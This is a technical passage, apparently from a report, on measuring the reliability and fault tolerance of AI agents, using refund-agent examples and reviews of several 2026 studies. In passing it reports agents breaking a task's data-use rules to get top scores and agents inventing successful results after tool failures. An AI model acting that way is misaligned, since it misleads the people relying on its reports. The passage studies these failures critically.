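The formula assumes that scores follow a normal distribution and that the tester already knows σ. Scores from eleven of the twelve configurations passed a normality test, but with only ten runs each, the test could detect only large departures from normality. A tester who has to estimate σ from the same few runs needs about 10 runs of each agent instead of the 9 in the table. Detecting a difference of 2 points with 95% power instead of 80% increases the number of runs per agent from 9 to 15.

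These numbers apply to a benchmark of 500 tasks. On 26 tasks with the same mixture of outcomes, detecting a 2-point difference would take about 170 runs of each agent. Both cases require roughly 4,400 attempts per agent in total.

### Uncertainty from the choice of tasks

The power calculation treats the 500 tasks as fixed. It estimates whether one agent would beat another on these tasks if both repeated them indefinitely. A buyer usually wants to know which agent will do better on other tasks of the same kind, and no number of repeats on the original tasks can fully show that.

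If the 500 tasks were a random sample from a large collection and DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym ran each one once, the standard error of its 34.4% score would be √(0.344 × 0.656 / 500), or 2.1 points. About half of the variance would come from differences between runs and the rest from the choice of tasks. Running each task ten times would reduce the standard error to 1.6 points, but no number of runs would bring it below 1.5, because repeating the same tasks doesn't reduce the variance from the choice of tasks.

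Testing two agents on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because a set that happens to be hard usually lowers both scores. The remaining uncertainty depends on how much the difference between the agents varies from task to task. Suppose one agent's success probability is 2 points higher on average, but the difference has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks. With 500 tasks, the choice of tasks adds a standard error of 0.9 points to the comparison. With 26 tasks, it adds 3.9 points, about twice the average difference.

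Adding new tasks therefore gives a better estimate of the average than repeating old ones when the number of attempts is fixed, because it reduces both kinds of uncertainty. Repeats are still necessary for measuring pass^k, and they are the right choice for a shop that handles only a few kinds of request and can test all of them.

### Fifty-two runs of one task

A company that wants an agent for one particular job doesn't have 500 tasks to average over. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied this situation in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, using a single machine-learning task. An agent had to improve a working program that predicts which US flights will leave late. The researchers then scored the improved program on a million flights the agent had never seen. The score was the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one.

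The researchers combined three scaffolds with two models and ran each of the six agents 52 times. The highest and lowest of the six average scores differed by 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs of the same agent. Rerunning a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so nearly all the variation came from the agents and the hosted models. The researchers could not hold the hosted models constant, and neither can anyone else who buys access to a model, because the hosting companies can change the software or request routing at any time.

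Comparing a few runs gave unreliable rankings. When the researchers compared two agents with the same model using three runs of each, the agent with the lower long-run average came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimated that telling the scaffolds apart on one model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. They chose the differences between scaffolds for this estimate after seeing the data, and they recommend basing the number of runs on the smallest difference that would change a decision. A company may not need to distinguish between agents this close.

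However, keeping the best program from three runs raised the median score by 0.0081, almost as much as switching to a larger model. But ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on data use, and these included the seven highest scores. A team that chose programs by score alone would often have picked one that broke the rules.

On flights from the following year, the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the original program. Repeating the test had not revealed this drop. More runs make an estimate more precise for the conditions of the test, but they can't correct for differences between those conditions and actual use.

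### Longer tasks

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 office tasks in 23 web applications, such as accounting and customer-management software. Most of the tasks took more than 100 steps, and the best agents fully completed only 3.8% of the 106 tasks.

Shi and colleagues ran some agents three times from the same starting state. On a task about an employee's grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 0%, 21% and 68% of the available points. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus earned 80%, 70% and 10%, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro earned 10% every time. For four models, taking the best of three runs raised the average partial score by about 8 points. Shi and colleagues attribute the variation to decisions early in a run, such as which application to open first or how long to keep trying to fill in an unfamiliar form. They rule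 out the environment because they reset it before each run. However, a reset restores the stored data but doesn't control how quickly pages load, and a language model graded some of the open-ended work, so page speed and grading may also have contributed.

One explanation for the low completion rate is that small chances of failure add up over many checks. If an agent passes each of 12 checks with an independent probability of 0.95, it passes all 12 with probability 0.95^12 = 0.54. If the refund agent makes four calls, and each independently succeeds 99% of the time, all four would succeed with probability 0.99^4 = 0.96.

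The checks are not independent, though. In one of the researchers' own examples, an agent registered a client as a person instead of a company, and four later checks on invoices, payment and balance failed as a result. When checks tend to pass or fail together, the probability of passing all of them is higher than the product of their individual probabilities. If all 12 always passed or failed together, it would be 0.95. The calculation is still useful for showing why long tasks are harder to complete without error, but it is a poor way to predict the success rate of a particular task.

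To study the effect of task length, Khanal and colleagues sorted 396 tasks by how long a person would need, from under 5 minutes to over 2 hours. They ran ten open-weight models on each task three times with each of two scaffolds, for 23,392 runs in all. With the simpler scaffold, average pass@1 was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones. GLM-4.5 Air ranked first on short tasks, at 94.9%, but fourth on very long ones, at 66.7%.

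The type of work mattered at least as much as its length. The average partial score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how many chances an agent has to go wrong. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task that takes a person as long may need 15 to 25.

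Khanal and colleagues also claim that reliability falls faster on longer tasks than it would if each step had an independent chance of failing, but the data do not support this in general. Their example is Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. They assume that a long task has four times as many steps, which gives a predicted success rate of 0.758^4 = 33% on long tasks, and the actual rate was 22%. However, eight of the ten models did better than the same calculation predicts.

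Their evidence on consistency is also weaker than the title suggests. They define their main curve in terms of pass^k but plot pass@1. Their measure of how task length amplifies variance uses variation across tasks, not across runs of the same task, and it follows almost entirely from the average success rates. Qwen3 32B succeeded 72.7% of the time on the shorter half of the tasks and 48.8% on the longer half. With these rates, p(1 − p) is 1.26 times as large for the longer half, which matches the published value. The study shows convincingly that average success falls on longer tasks, but not that the same task becomes less repeatable as it gets longer.

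### Showing that failures are rare

Comparing averages is of little help if the question is whether an agent ever pays a customer twice. Suppose the true probability of this failure is q in each run. The probability of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − q)^n. To find the largest q that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 0.05 and solve for q. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small q the logarithm of 1 − q is about −q, so

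q ≈ 3 / n.

After n clean runs, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Ten clean runs only show that it is below 26% (the approximation gives 30%). The exact numbers for higher standards are:

| Reliability to show on one task | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |
| 99.999% | 299,572 |

If one run fails, the tester needs about 4,740 runs in total to show 99.9% reliability. An agent that is exactly 99.9% reliable has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. To have an 80% chance, an agent must fail no more than about once in 13,400 runs.

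The bound applies to the mixture of tasks in the test. If a tester spreads 3,000 clean runs evenly over ten kinds of refund, the bound on the average failure rate is 0.1%, but each kind has only 300 runs, so its own bound is 1%. If the oracle misses half of the double payments, the bound on their true average rate doubles to 0.2%. If the model's host changes the software halfway through, the earlier runs may be evidence about a different agent.

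The cost depends heavily on the task. Khanal and colleagues paid about half a cent per run, so 3,000 runs would cost about $15. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's runs cost $0.45 to $10.67 each at list prices, depending on the agent, so 3,000 would cost about $1,350 to $32,000.

### How many nines are enough

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 99.9% is three nines and 99.999% is five. In *New Paper*, a blog post about their Princeton study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that consistency and predictable failure matter for autonomous agents in high-stakes settings until their accuracy reaches three to five nines. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level.

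They raise several objections to their own view. One is that high accuracy might make unpredictable failures tolerable well before 99.9%, perhaps at 99%. They reject this for high-stakes work but do not calculate where the threshold should be. Another is that reliability is improving slowly only in comparison with accuracy. If the trend they measured continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years. They reject the straight line because they expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be as hard as the last, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take as much work as going from 90% to 99%. This is reasonable, but they offer no data for it and say themselves that it remains to be seen. They also admit that their choice of reliability measures is partly subjective.

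Rabanser and colleagues accept lower reliability when a person reviews the agent's work, as with a programming assistant whose suggestions the programmer can reject. But the reviewer has to catch the errors. If an agent gets 1% of refunds wrong and a clerk catches nine out of ten mistakes, 0.1% of refunds are still wrong, so the agent and clerk together are 99.9% reliable.

How reliable a shop's refund agent must be depends mainly on what a failure costs. At 1,000 refunds a day, 99% accuracy means ten wrong refunds a day, 99.9% means one, and 99.999% means one every hundred days. The shop might accept ten a day if the typical mistake is refunding a $6 delivery charge, for a total of $60. It could not accept that rate for a mistake that refunds every order in the database. The shop should therefore set a separate limit for each kind of failure and do enough runs to test each limit.

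## Choosing which failures to simulate

A refund service can be down for a second or for a day, and it can fail before or after it pays the customer. An agent that handles one of these failures well may handle another badly, so the result of a fault-injection test depends on which failures the tester chooses. The tester records these failures in a fault profile, along with how often each one occurs and how long it lasts.

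### Four choices

For each failure, the tester chooses what fails, how long it lasts, which calls it affects and where it strikes relative to the effect.

A failure is either a timing failure, in which the reply arrives late or never, or a content failure, in which the reply arrives but is wrong or unusable. Content failures include error messages and silent faults, in which the reply looks normal but is wrong.

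A fault's persistence is how long it lasts. A permanent fault affects every call until someone outside the run repairs it. A transient fault goes away on its own, so a retry succeeds, and an intermittent one comes and goes. If the refund service stays down, an agent can't finish the task, and the best it can do is stop and say so, but an agent that blindly retries will look excellent if every fault in the test is transient. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a study of agents that work with files, databases and web requests, sets persistence separately for each kind of fault. In its tests, a retry after a timeout succeeds half the time, while a retry after a "permission denied" error always fails. If the retries are independent, an agent that tries up to three more times gets past 87.5% of the timeouts and none of the permission errors.

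The simplest way to choose which calls fail is to give every call the same probability of failing. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) does this with probabilities from 0 to 0.5, and points out that longer tasks have more faults as a result. At a probability of 0.2, a four-call refund has at least one fault 59% of the time, and a ten-call task 89% of the time. A lower score on the longer task may therefore only reflect more faults.

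The tester can instead choose a particular call to fail. In one task in *I-PTC* (2026), the first request for a payment app's transaction history fails and the next one succeeds. The failure occurs only if the agent makes that call. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), two kinds of fault could occur only in calls to a chosen tool. Although the correct solution uses that tool, the faults occurred in only 71% and 74% of the trials meant to test them. Timeouts, which could affect calls to any tool, occurred in 99%.

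The researchers left out the trials without a fault, leaving 1,694 of 1,920. This makes sense for measuring how agents respond to faults, but it can distort comparisons between agents. If one agent reaches the refund step in 95 of 100 runs and another in only 50, the second agent's 50 may be the easier cases. A report should include how often each fault occurred.

### Three places to strike the refund call

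A tester can simulate a fault in the call to issue_refund before the payment company pays, after it pays but before the reply arrives, or in the content of the reply. The table applies to a service that does not recognise repeated requests.

| Where the fault strikes | What the agent receives | Paid so far | Agent's next action | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | Timeout | $0 | Refunds $40 again | $40 |
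| After the payment, before the reply arrives | Timeout | $40 | Refunds $40 again | $80 |
| In the content of the reply | "Refunded $4" | $40 | Refunds the "missing" $36 | $76 |

As in the earlier timeout example, the agent can't tell the failures in the first two rows apart. An agent that always retries would get full marks on a test that always blocks the call before the payment, as would an agent that always assumes the payment went through on a test that always loses the reply. The tester therefore needs both cases, with the same error message and the same delay. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) applies this rule to scoring by replaying each of the agent's decisions in every hidden situation that could have produced the same timeout.

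When a write times out, any difference in the error message between writes that took effect and writes that didn't would tell the agent which had happened. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, made the messages byte-identical and checked whether agents could still tell the cases apart. The agents' next action was the same in 87% of 136 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the timed-out write had taken effect. It was the same in 82% of pairs without that difference, so the agents apparently couldn't tell.

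Failures can also occur at other points. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) lists five, including a failure in the middle of a change, a crash after the reply arrives but before the agent's program saves its progress, and a failure while the agent is undoing an earlier action. Li also tests requests that are still on their way when the agent gives up and that take effect later.

### How an injector works

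An injector is usually a proxy, a program that passes messages between the agent and its tools. The agent calls the proxy as if it were the tool, so neither the agent nor the tool needs changes. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) describe their injector, MCP-Injector, which observes each call, decides whether to inject a fault, acts on the decision and records what it did.

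When the refund agent calls issue_refund, an injector reads the tool's name and the arguments, order 1001 and 40 dollars. It checks the fault profile and any fault already in progress, and uses a random number if the profile calls for one. It can then return an error without forwarding the call, so no money moves. It can also forward the call and either change the amount in the reply or discard the reply, and in both cases the customer has the money. The injector logs the fault so that the tester can later distinguish a run in which the agent handled a fault from one in which no fault occurred.

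MCP-Injector can do the first two but not the third. It returns an error message or drops the call instead of making the real call, and its content faults change the reply but still deliver it. So it can't test the case in the second row of the table, where the payment goes through but the reply is lost.

### What a random seed repeats

Injectors that choose faults at random usually start from a seed, a number that determines the whole sequence of random choices. Reusing a seed repeats the same test for an ordinary program that makes the same calls every time, but it may not for an agent, because an agent's calls can change from run to run.

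Suppose a seed produces the sequence "no fault, fault, no fault, no fault, no fault". In one run, the agent reads the order and then issues the refund, so the refund fails. In the next, it reads the order twice before issuing the refund, so the second read fails and the refund succeeds. The injector made the same choices in both runs, but only the first run tested a failed refund. Iannillo and colleagues therefore claim only that their injector makes the same decisions given the same seed and the same history of calls, and they say that whole runs are not exactly repeatable.

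Li solves part of the problem by attaching each fault to a particular call, such as the first one that matches a given tool and arguments. If the service would have rejected that call anyway, the agent gets the real error and the fault is held for the next match. With this rule, the refund would have failed in both runs in the example.

A seed can also undermine a comparison if it depends on the method being tested. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, the seed for each possible fault combines the task, the step, the trial and several other values, including the recovery method. The methods would therefore normally face different faults, although the paper describes the faults as matched. This makes the comparison noisier than a matched one.

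Recording real replies and playing them back makes more of a run repeatable. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) runs an agent once with its real tools and saves every reply. It then runs the agent again with one reply altered and answers matching calls from the saved copy. Once the agent departs from the recording, its calls go to the real tools again, so the refund agent should use test copies of those tools.

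Even when the same fault hits the same call, a run can show different failures depending on the agent's later calls. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that these calls may reveal the correct value in time, too late or not at all. If the refund service reports 4 dollars instead of 40, one agent may look up the payment and see the correct amount, while another writes to the customer immediately. If both tell the customer 4 dollars, the first agent ignored evidence that the second never saw. The tester has to read the trajectory as well as the final result to tell these failures apart.

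### ChaosLLM

MCP-Injector grew out of *ChaosLLM*, a small 2025 study by Iannillo. He put an injector between an agent and its tools so that the tools were unreachable, slow or unresponsive, or returned wrong results. The five tasks were simple, such as splitting a restaurant bill with a calculator. Over 225 runs, GPT-4 succeeded 64% of the time, a smaller GPT-4 model 55% and o3 79%.

Many of the successes did not involve recovering from a failure. Slow tools had no effect, because the agent waited and the 60-second limit left plenty of time. When a tool stopped responding, the agent succeeded only in runs where it worked out the answer without ever calling that tool. That approach works for splitting a bill, but a refund agent can't pay a customer without calling the refund service.

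Every fault in the study lasted for the whole run. Iannillo called this a limitation because most production incidents are transient, and made faults that change over time a priority for future work.

### MCP-Injector's fault profile

Iannillo and colleagues added transient and intermittent faults, moved the injector to MCP and based the mix of faults on bug reports. They collected discussion threads about problems and code changes from 1,774 public repositories of MCP servers. They filtered the threads and used GPT-4o to classify the remaining 57,240 by the type and persistence of the failure. Of these, 42,411 did not describe a failure and 1,005 were too unclear to use, which left 13,824.

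Six kinds of fault, each with three possible persistences, give 18 combinations. The probability that the injector picks a combination is its share of the 13,824 threads. Adding up the three persistences for each kind of fault gives these shares:

| Fault | What the injector does | Share of profile |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | Returns an error message | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output | Replaces about 35% of the words or values in the reply | 13.7% |
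| Silent drop | Never replies | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | Returns the wrong type of data | 4.0% |
| Delayed response | Adds a 30-second delay | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | Makes small changes to about 8% of the words | 1.4% |

Permanent faults make up 91.3% of the profile, intermittent ones 8.0% and transient ones 0.75%. Permanent error messages alone account for 65.6%.

### The experiment and its results

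Iannillo and colleagues tested two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. They combined each model with each of three agent frameworks: the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangChain, and the planning loop that comes with MCP-Bench, a benchmark for agents that use MCP tools. They used MCP-Bench's method to generate 25 tasks, each involving one server with several tools.

Each combination ran every task three times without the proxy, three times with the proxy but no faults, and three times with faults. This made 1,350 runs, 450 of them with faults. The other 900 provided a baseline and showed that the proxy did not measurably change the scores. GPT-4o mini graded each completed run five times on a scale from 0 to 10, and the median was the run's score. Runs that crashed or timed out scored 0 in the main comparison.

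With faults, the average score for completing the task fell 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23. Most agents still produced an answer, and the score fell 57% even among runs that finished both with and without faults, so the drop came mainly from worse answers rather than unfinished runs.

No fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs, either because the agent never called a tool or because an intermittent fault never activated. Without these runs, the drop was 67%, which comes closer to the effect of an actual fault. The drop with them included measures the effect of assigning an agent to the fault condition. The 67% figure may still be biased, because agents that avoid their tools are not a random sample.

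The larger model was not measurably better at coping with faults. The researchers divided each score with faults by the matching score without them. The difference in this ratio between the two models was −0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.37. In runs with faults, the larger model finished 91.1% and the smaller one 95.6%, but this difference could also be due to chance. The paper's subtitle, *Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance*, is too broad for two models from one family and an interval this wide.

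The faults also left little room for a better model to perform better. The injector picks a fault at the first tool call, and a permanent fault affects every later call to every tool. Permanent error messages and permanent silent drops together make up 73% of the profile. In runs with these faults, no tool worked at any point, so the agent could only answer from memory or give up. A larger model might still be better at recovering from a brief outage or switching to a tool that works.

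The evidence on frameworks is weak too. Agents built with LangChain lost the fewest points. Agents using the MCP-Bench loop lost 0.93 points more than those agents (interval 0.01 to 1.86), and agents using the OpenAI framework lost 0.84 more (the interval included zero). The researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they call the result suggestive.

The frameworks also encountered different numbers of faults, averaging 8.6 per run for the MCP-Bench loop, 2.3 for LangChain and 1.8 for the OpenAI framework. After a failed call, the MCP-Bench loop switched to a different tool 68% of the time. Switching is sensible if one tool is down, but in this test it usually led to another broken tool. The ranking could be different in a test where only one tool fails.

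### What the scores leave out

The language model grader scored the answers and the use of tools, not the state of any stored records. If a refund agent marked an order as refunded after the payment had failed, such a grader might detect the mistake in the trajectory, but the score would not measure the damage. Many of the tasks only involved looking up information or doing calculations, so there were often no records that an agent could damage.

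Broken tools can also prevent damage. If every call returns an error, the refund agent can't read order 1001, pay the customer or change the record. The dangerous case, in which the payment works but the record update fails, occurs only if the fault starts partway through the task or affects a single tool.

The scores also penalised honest behaviour. One agent scored 0 on every measure after reporting that its map search was unavailable and offering to try something else. Another converted units from memory instead of calling its tool, so it avoided the simulated fault and scored 9.3 for completing the task. The drop from 8.08 to 3.23 therefore reflects both bad answers and reasonable decisions to stop. The researchers acknowledge this tension in the grading.

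### How realistic the profile is

The profile reflects the faults people report on GitHub, which are not the same as the faults agents encounter. People have more reason to report a tool that fails every day than a call that works on the second attempt. The threads contained 12,616 permanent faults and 104 transient ones, a ratio of 121 to 1. If people are 121 times as likely to report a permanent fault as a transient one, the two kinds are equally common in reality. If they are 1,000 times as likely, transient faults make up 89% of the total.

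*Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) also lists issues from the repositories such as missing files and tools that developers registered incorrectly. These problems last until someone changes the software or its setup, so they count as permanent. A shop would probably find most of them before it let an agent issue refunds. The failures that remain once the agent is working, such as a few minutes of overload at the payment company, are less likely to appear in a server's bug reports.

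A related study by some of the same researchers provides good evidence that these types of fault are real, but not of how often they occur. In *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) started with 1,774 repositories from the same two directories, narrowed them to 473 and examined 833 confirmed faults by hand. They then surveyed 55 developers, who had on average experienced 20 of the 27 types. The survey doesn't measure frequency, because a developer who has seen a fault once counts the same as one who sees it every day.

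The mix of failures researchers find also depends heavily on where they look. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) compared agent failures on GitHub with those in research papers. Failures of external tools made up 26.3% of the GitHub cases and 2.8% of the cases from papers, while planning failures made up 0.7% and 8.1%, respectively. Li, Bahsoon and Chen warn that these differences may reflect which failures each source makes visible rather than how often they happen.

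Iannillo and colleagues recognise the bias and call theirs a stress profile. They defend it by citing a study of 520 software faults from space missions, 61.4% of which were bugs that reproduce reliably. But that study also counted software defects, not failed calls, and 61.4% is well below 91.3%.

Permanent faults made up 99.5% of the 1,905 faults that the injector produced, an even larger share than in the profile. A permanent fault repeats at every call, while an intermittent error message, once picked, had only about a 2% chance of appearing at each call, and half of the runs made no more than about two calls. The researchers derived the 2% from the number of intermittent reports relative to permanent ones. That ratio reflects how many people reported each kind, but not how often an intermittent fault appears while it lasts. The experiment produced only nine transient or intermittent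 faults, so the researchers rightly draw no conclusions about either kind.

The profile also doesn't include a rate of failure in actual use. In runs where at least one fault occurred, the average score fell from 8.15 to 2.72. If 1% of a company's runs had faults like these, its overall average would fall by only about 0.05 points. The experiment shows what agents do when their tools stay broken, but the 60% drop doesn't predict how far scores would fall in any real system.

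A shop can get better frequencies from its own logs, which include short failures that nobody reports. It still shouldn't inject faults at their natural rate, because useful cases would be too rare. If one refund call in 500 times out, a tester would need about 50,000 runs to see 100 timeouts. It is more efficient to force a timeout in every run, test the cases where the payment went through separately from those where it didn't, and apply the real frequencies afterwards. At 1,000 refunds a day, the shop would have about two timeouts. If the payment has gone through in half of them, and the agent pays again in 20% of such cases in tests, the shop should expect about one double payment every five days.

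## Recovery from errors that the tool reports

When a tool returns an error message, the agent has to choose what to do next. The right choice depends on how long the fault will last and whether the failed call was a read, such as get_order, or a write, such as issue_refund.

### Possible responses

| Response | After a failed read | After a failed write |
|---|---|---|
| Retry at once | Safe, and often enough for a brief fault | May pay the customer twice |
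| Wait, then retry | Right for a rate limit or an overloaded service | Waiting alone doesn't remove the risk of paying twice |
| Correct the call and retry | Right if the error names a bad argument | Usually safe, because the service rejected the request |
| Use another route | Fine if the other source is up to date | Store credit, for example, may duplicate a refund that went through |
| Ask someone | Useful if information or permission is missing | Staff can look up the payment, but the customer may not see it for days |
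| Stop and report | Right if the fault is permanent | Right if the agent admits that it doesn't know whether the refund went through |
| Carry on as if nothing happened | The agent has to invent the order details | The order may say "refunded" when no money has moved |

The risk of repeating a write, such as a payment, depends on the error. A rate limit error normally means that the service rejected the request before acting on it, so the agent can wait and send it again. After a timeout, the agent can't tell whether the payment went through. The same can be true after a general server error, because the service may have failed after making the payment.

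### What retries can fix

Suppose a task takes five calls, and each attempt at a call has an independent 20% chance of failing. An agent that never retries completes 0.8^5 = 33% of its runs. If it retries each call up to twice, a call fails only when all three attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.2^3 = 0.008. The agent then completes 0.992^5 = 96% of its runs.

If the faults are permanent, retries don't help and the agent's completion rate stays at 33%. If half of them are permanent and the other half disappear on the first retry, the rate is 0.9^5 = 59%. The same agent's completion rate can therefore range from 33% to 96%, depending on how persistent the tester makes the faults.

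Real attempts are rarely independent, because an outage affects every attempt made while it lasts. If the order database is down for 30 seconds, five retries one second apart will all fail. If the agent waits 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds between attempts, the last retry comes after 31 seconds and succeeds.

Retrying a failed call doesn't require a language model, because the scaffold (the code around the model) can do it. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) reports that Google's agent framework can retry a failed tool up to three times and that LangChain offers a similar feature. A tester should record whether the scaffold or the model retried a call, because their attempts multiply. If the scaffold tries each call three times and the model makes the call three times, the service receives nine requests.

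### The Princeton scores for fault robustness

As with agents A and B earlier, the fault robustness score is accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1. Of the faults Rabanser and colleagues injected, 30% were timeouts, 25% server errors, 20% rate limits and 15% network errors. The remaining 10% were incomplete, unreadable or empty replies. On Princeton's leaderboard, the 15 agents score between 0.81 and 1.00. Twelve score at least 0.95, including eight that score 1.00.

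These scores look impressive for a fault rate of 20%, but few of the faults seem to have reached the agents. The paper's text describes an agent that may retry a failed call up to three times. In the accompanying pseudocode, however, the code that injects the fault also does the retrying. Its three attempts succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the agent sees an error only if all three fail:

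0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105.

If the actual program works this way, the agent sees an error in 0.2 × 0.105 = 2.1% of its calls. In a five-call task, the agent would see no errors in 90% of runs, so even an agent that gave up at the first error would score about 0.90. In a ten-call task, it would score about 0.81, which is the lowest score on the leaderboard. The many scores of 1.00 suggest that most agents cope with the errors they see, but they see too few for this to be a demanding test.

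The pseudocode also returns the final error without making the real call. A refund that appears to fail in this test has therefore never gone through, so repeating it is always safe.

A separate experiment supports the view that agents handle many reported errors well. Mazumder and Lia tested five combinations of model and agent loop with four faults in which a tool failed to run properly. On average, the agents passed between 8.6 and 10 of 10 trials, depending on the fault, but one agent, built on a Llama model, passed only 3 of 10 with one of the faults.

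### What the ratio hides

Suppose an agent receives ten refund requests. It handles requests 1 to 8 correctly when everything works, and requests 3 to 10 correctly when there are faults. Its score is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, although the faults run failed requests 1 and 2, which the agent had handled correctly without faults. The agent repeated six of its eight original successes, or 75%.

Faults may not have caused those two failures. Agent D from the earlier example, which solves every task with probability 0.8, would repeat only 80% of its successes in a second run without faults, so the tester needs such a run for comparison. If an agent repeats 95% of its successes without faults and 75% with them, the faults probably caused most of the difference.

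The ratio also treats all failures alike. Two agents might each get 80 of 100 refunds right normally and 72 with simulated faults. In the eight extra failures, one agent stops and passes the case to a clerk, while the other pays the customer twice. Both score 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90. The τ-bench oracle checks the database, so a duplicate refund fails the run. But GAIA only compares the agent's short answer with the correct one, so an agent could leave files damaged and still pass.

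A weak agent can get a perfect score for fault robustness, as agent B does. The least accurate agent on the leaderboard scores 1.00 but solves only 16.7% of tasks.

Finally, the cap at 1 hides chance improvements under faults but not chance declines. An agent that solves 30% of tasks without faults and 36% with them scores 1, though the improvement is almost certainly due to chance. If the two accuracies were reversed, the score would be 0.83. An agent unaffected by faults will therefore average slightly less than 1. Reporting both accuracies avoids this problem.

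### When every fault reaches the agent

Lewandowska's *Beyond Success Rate*, from a 2026 workshop at the AI conference AAAI, describes a framework with no hidden retries. It places an injector between agents and two existing benchmarks: ToolBench, which uses real web services, and WebArena, which simulates websites. At each step, the injector has probability δ of replacing the tool's reply with a fault. The faults include server errors, timeouts, malformed or implausible replies, and tools that have become permanently unavailable.

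The share of tasks that the agents completed fell steadily as the rate rose:

| Model | No faults | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla-7B | 71.2% | 58.7% | 51.2% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| ToolLLaMA-7B | 75.8% | 65.4% | 58.9% | 52.1% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.5% | 78.2% | 73.1% | 68.9% | 58.7% |

At δ = 0.2, the nominal fault rate in the Princeton study, GPT-4 Turbo's ratio is 73.1 / 84.5 = 0.87. It must have recovered from many faults. It took an average of 3.8 steps per task without faults, so if it had given up at the first fault, its success rate would have been roughly 0.845 × 0.8^3.8 = 36%.

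Lewandowska also counted how often an agent identified a fault and took a plausible next step. GPT-4 Turbo did this for 65.8% of server errors and similar failures, 52.1% of malformed or implausible replies and 43.5% of permanent changes to the tools. The order is believable, since an error code is easier to notice than an implausible value such as a negative price.

The study's details are less reliable. The models are old, and the study pools the two benchmarks and reports no repeated runs or confidence intervals. Some of its numbers are also hard to reconcile. At δ = 0.3, Gorilla-7B recovered from only 28.1% of faults. Even if its runs had taken no more than their usual 4.2 steps, only about 36% would have avoided an unrecovered fault. If those 36% had succeeded at the usual rate of 71.2%, the agent would have completed about 26% of its tasks. The study reports 45.3%, so either many unrecovered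 faults did no harm or the measure of recovery is unreliable.

The study's breakdown of bad responses has a similar problem. It gives the figures as shares of all injected faults, but they add up to 100%, which leaves no room for recoveries. They are more likely shares of the faults from which agents did not recover. On that reading, agents misdiagnosed the error in 24.1% of unrecovered faults, let it cause further errors in 21.8%, ignored it in 18.3%, repeated the same call endlessly in 15.4% and invented a successful result in 12.7%. They explained the problem and stopped in only 7.7%.

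### Why the results differ so much

The 60% drop under MCP-Injector would be a ratio of only 0.40, probably mainly because its faults lasted longer. Its typical fault broke every tool for the rest of the run, whereas in the Princeton pseudocode, the next call after an error has about a 98% chance of returning a normal result.

The agents also encountered faults far more often in Iannillo and colleagues' study, where 88% of runs with injection had at least one fault, compared with about 10% for a five-call task under the Princeton pseudocode.

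The tasks and scoring also widen the gap. Each MCP-Injector task depended on a single server, while a GAIA agent that can't open one web page may find the answer on another. A score from 0 to 10 can drop when an answer is only slightly worse, whereas a GAIA answer is either right or wrong. The models differed as well, so no one has isolated how much each factor contributes. An experiment could isolate the effect of fault duration by varying it while keeping the agent, tasks and scoring the same.

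### The same error in a different place

An agent's response to an error also depends on where the error appears in the conversation. Woo and colleagues tested this with 60 invented scenarios and six read-only tools that look up things such as orders and parcels. In each scenario the tool returned one of three kinds of error:

- After a temporary error, such as a dropped connection, the correct action was to repeat the call.
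- After a fixable error, which named a bad value, it was to correct the value and call again.
- After an unrecoverable error, such as a refusal of permission, it was to stop and tell the user.

The researchers presented each error in four ways. They either left it in the tool's reply, where agents normally receive it, or deleted the failed call from the conversation and described the error in a note added to the user's message. They tested both versions with and without a sentence of advice, which for temporary errors ended "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." They ran each of the six models through 720 conversations at temperature 0, on software that produces identical output on repeated runs, so differences between presentations could not be random noise.

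Two of the models show how much the presentation mattered. The table gives the share of conversations in which the next action was correct:

| Model and error | Tool reply | Tool reply with advice | Note | Note with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, temporary | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, fixable | 2% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, unrecoverable | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, temporary | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
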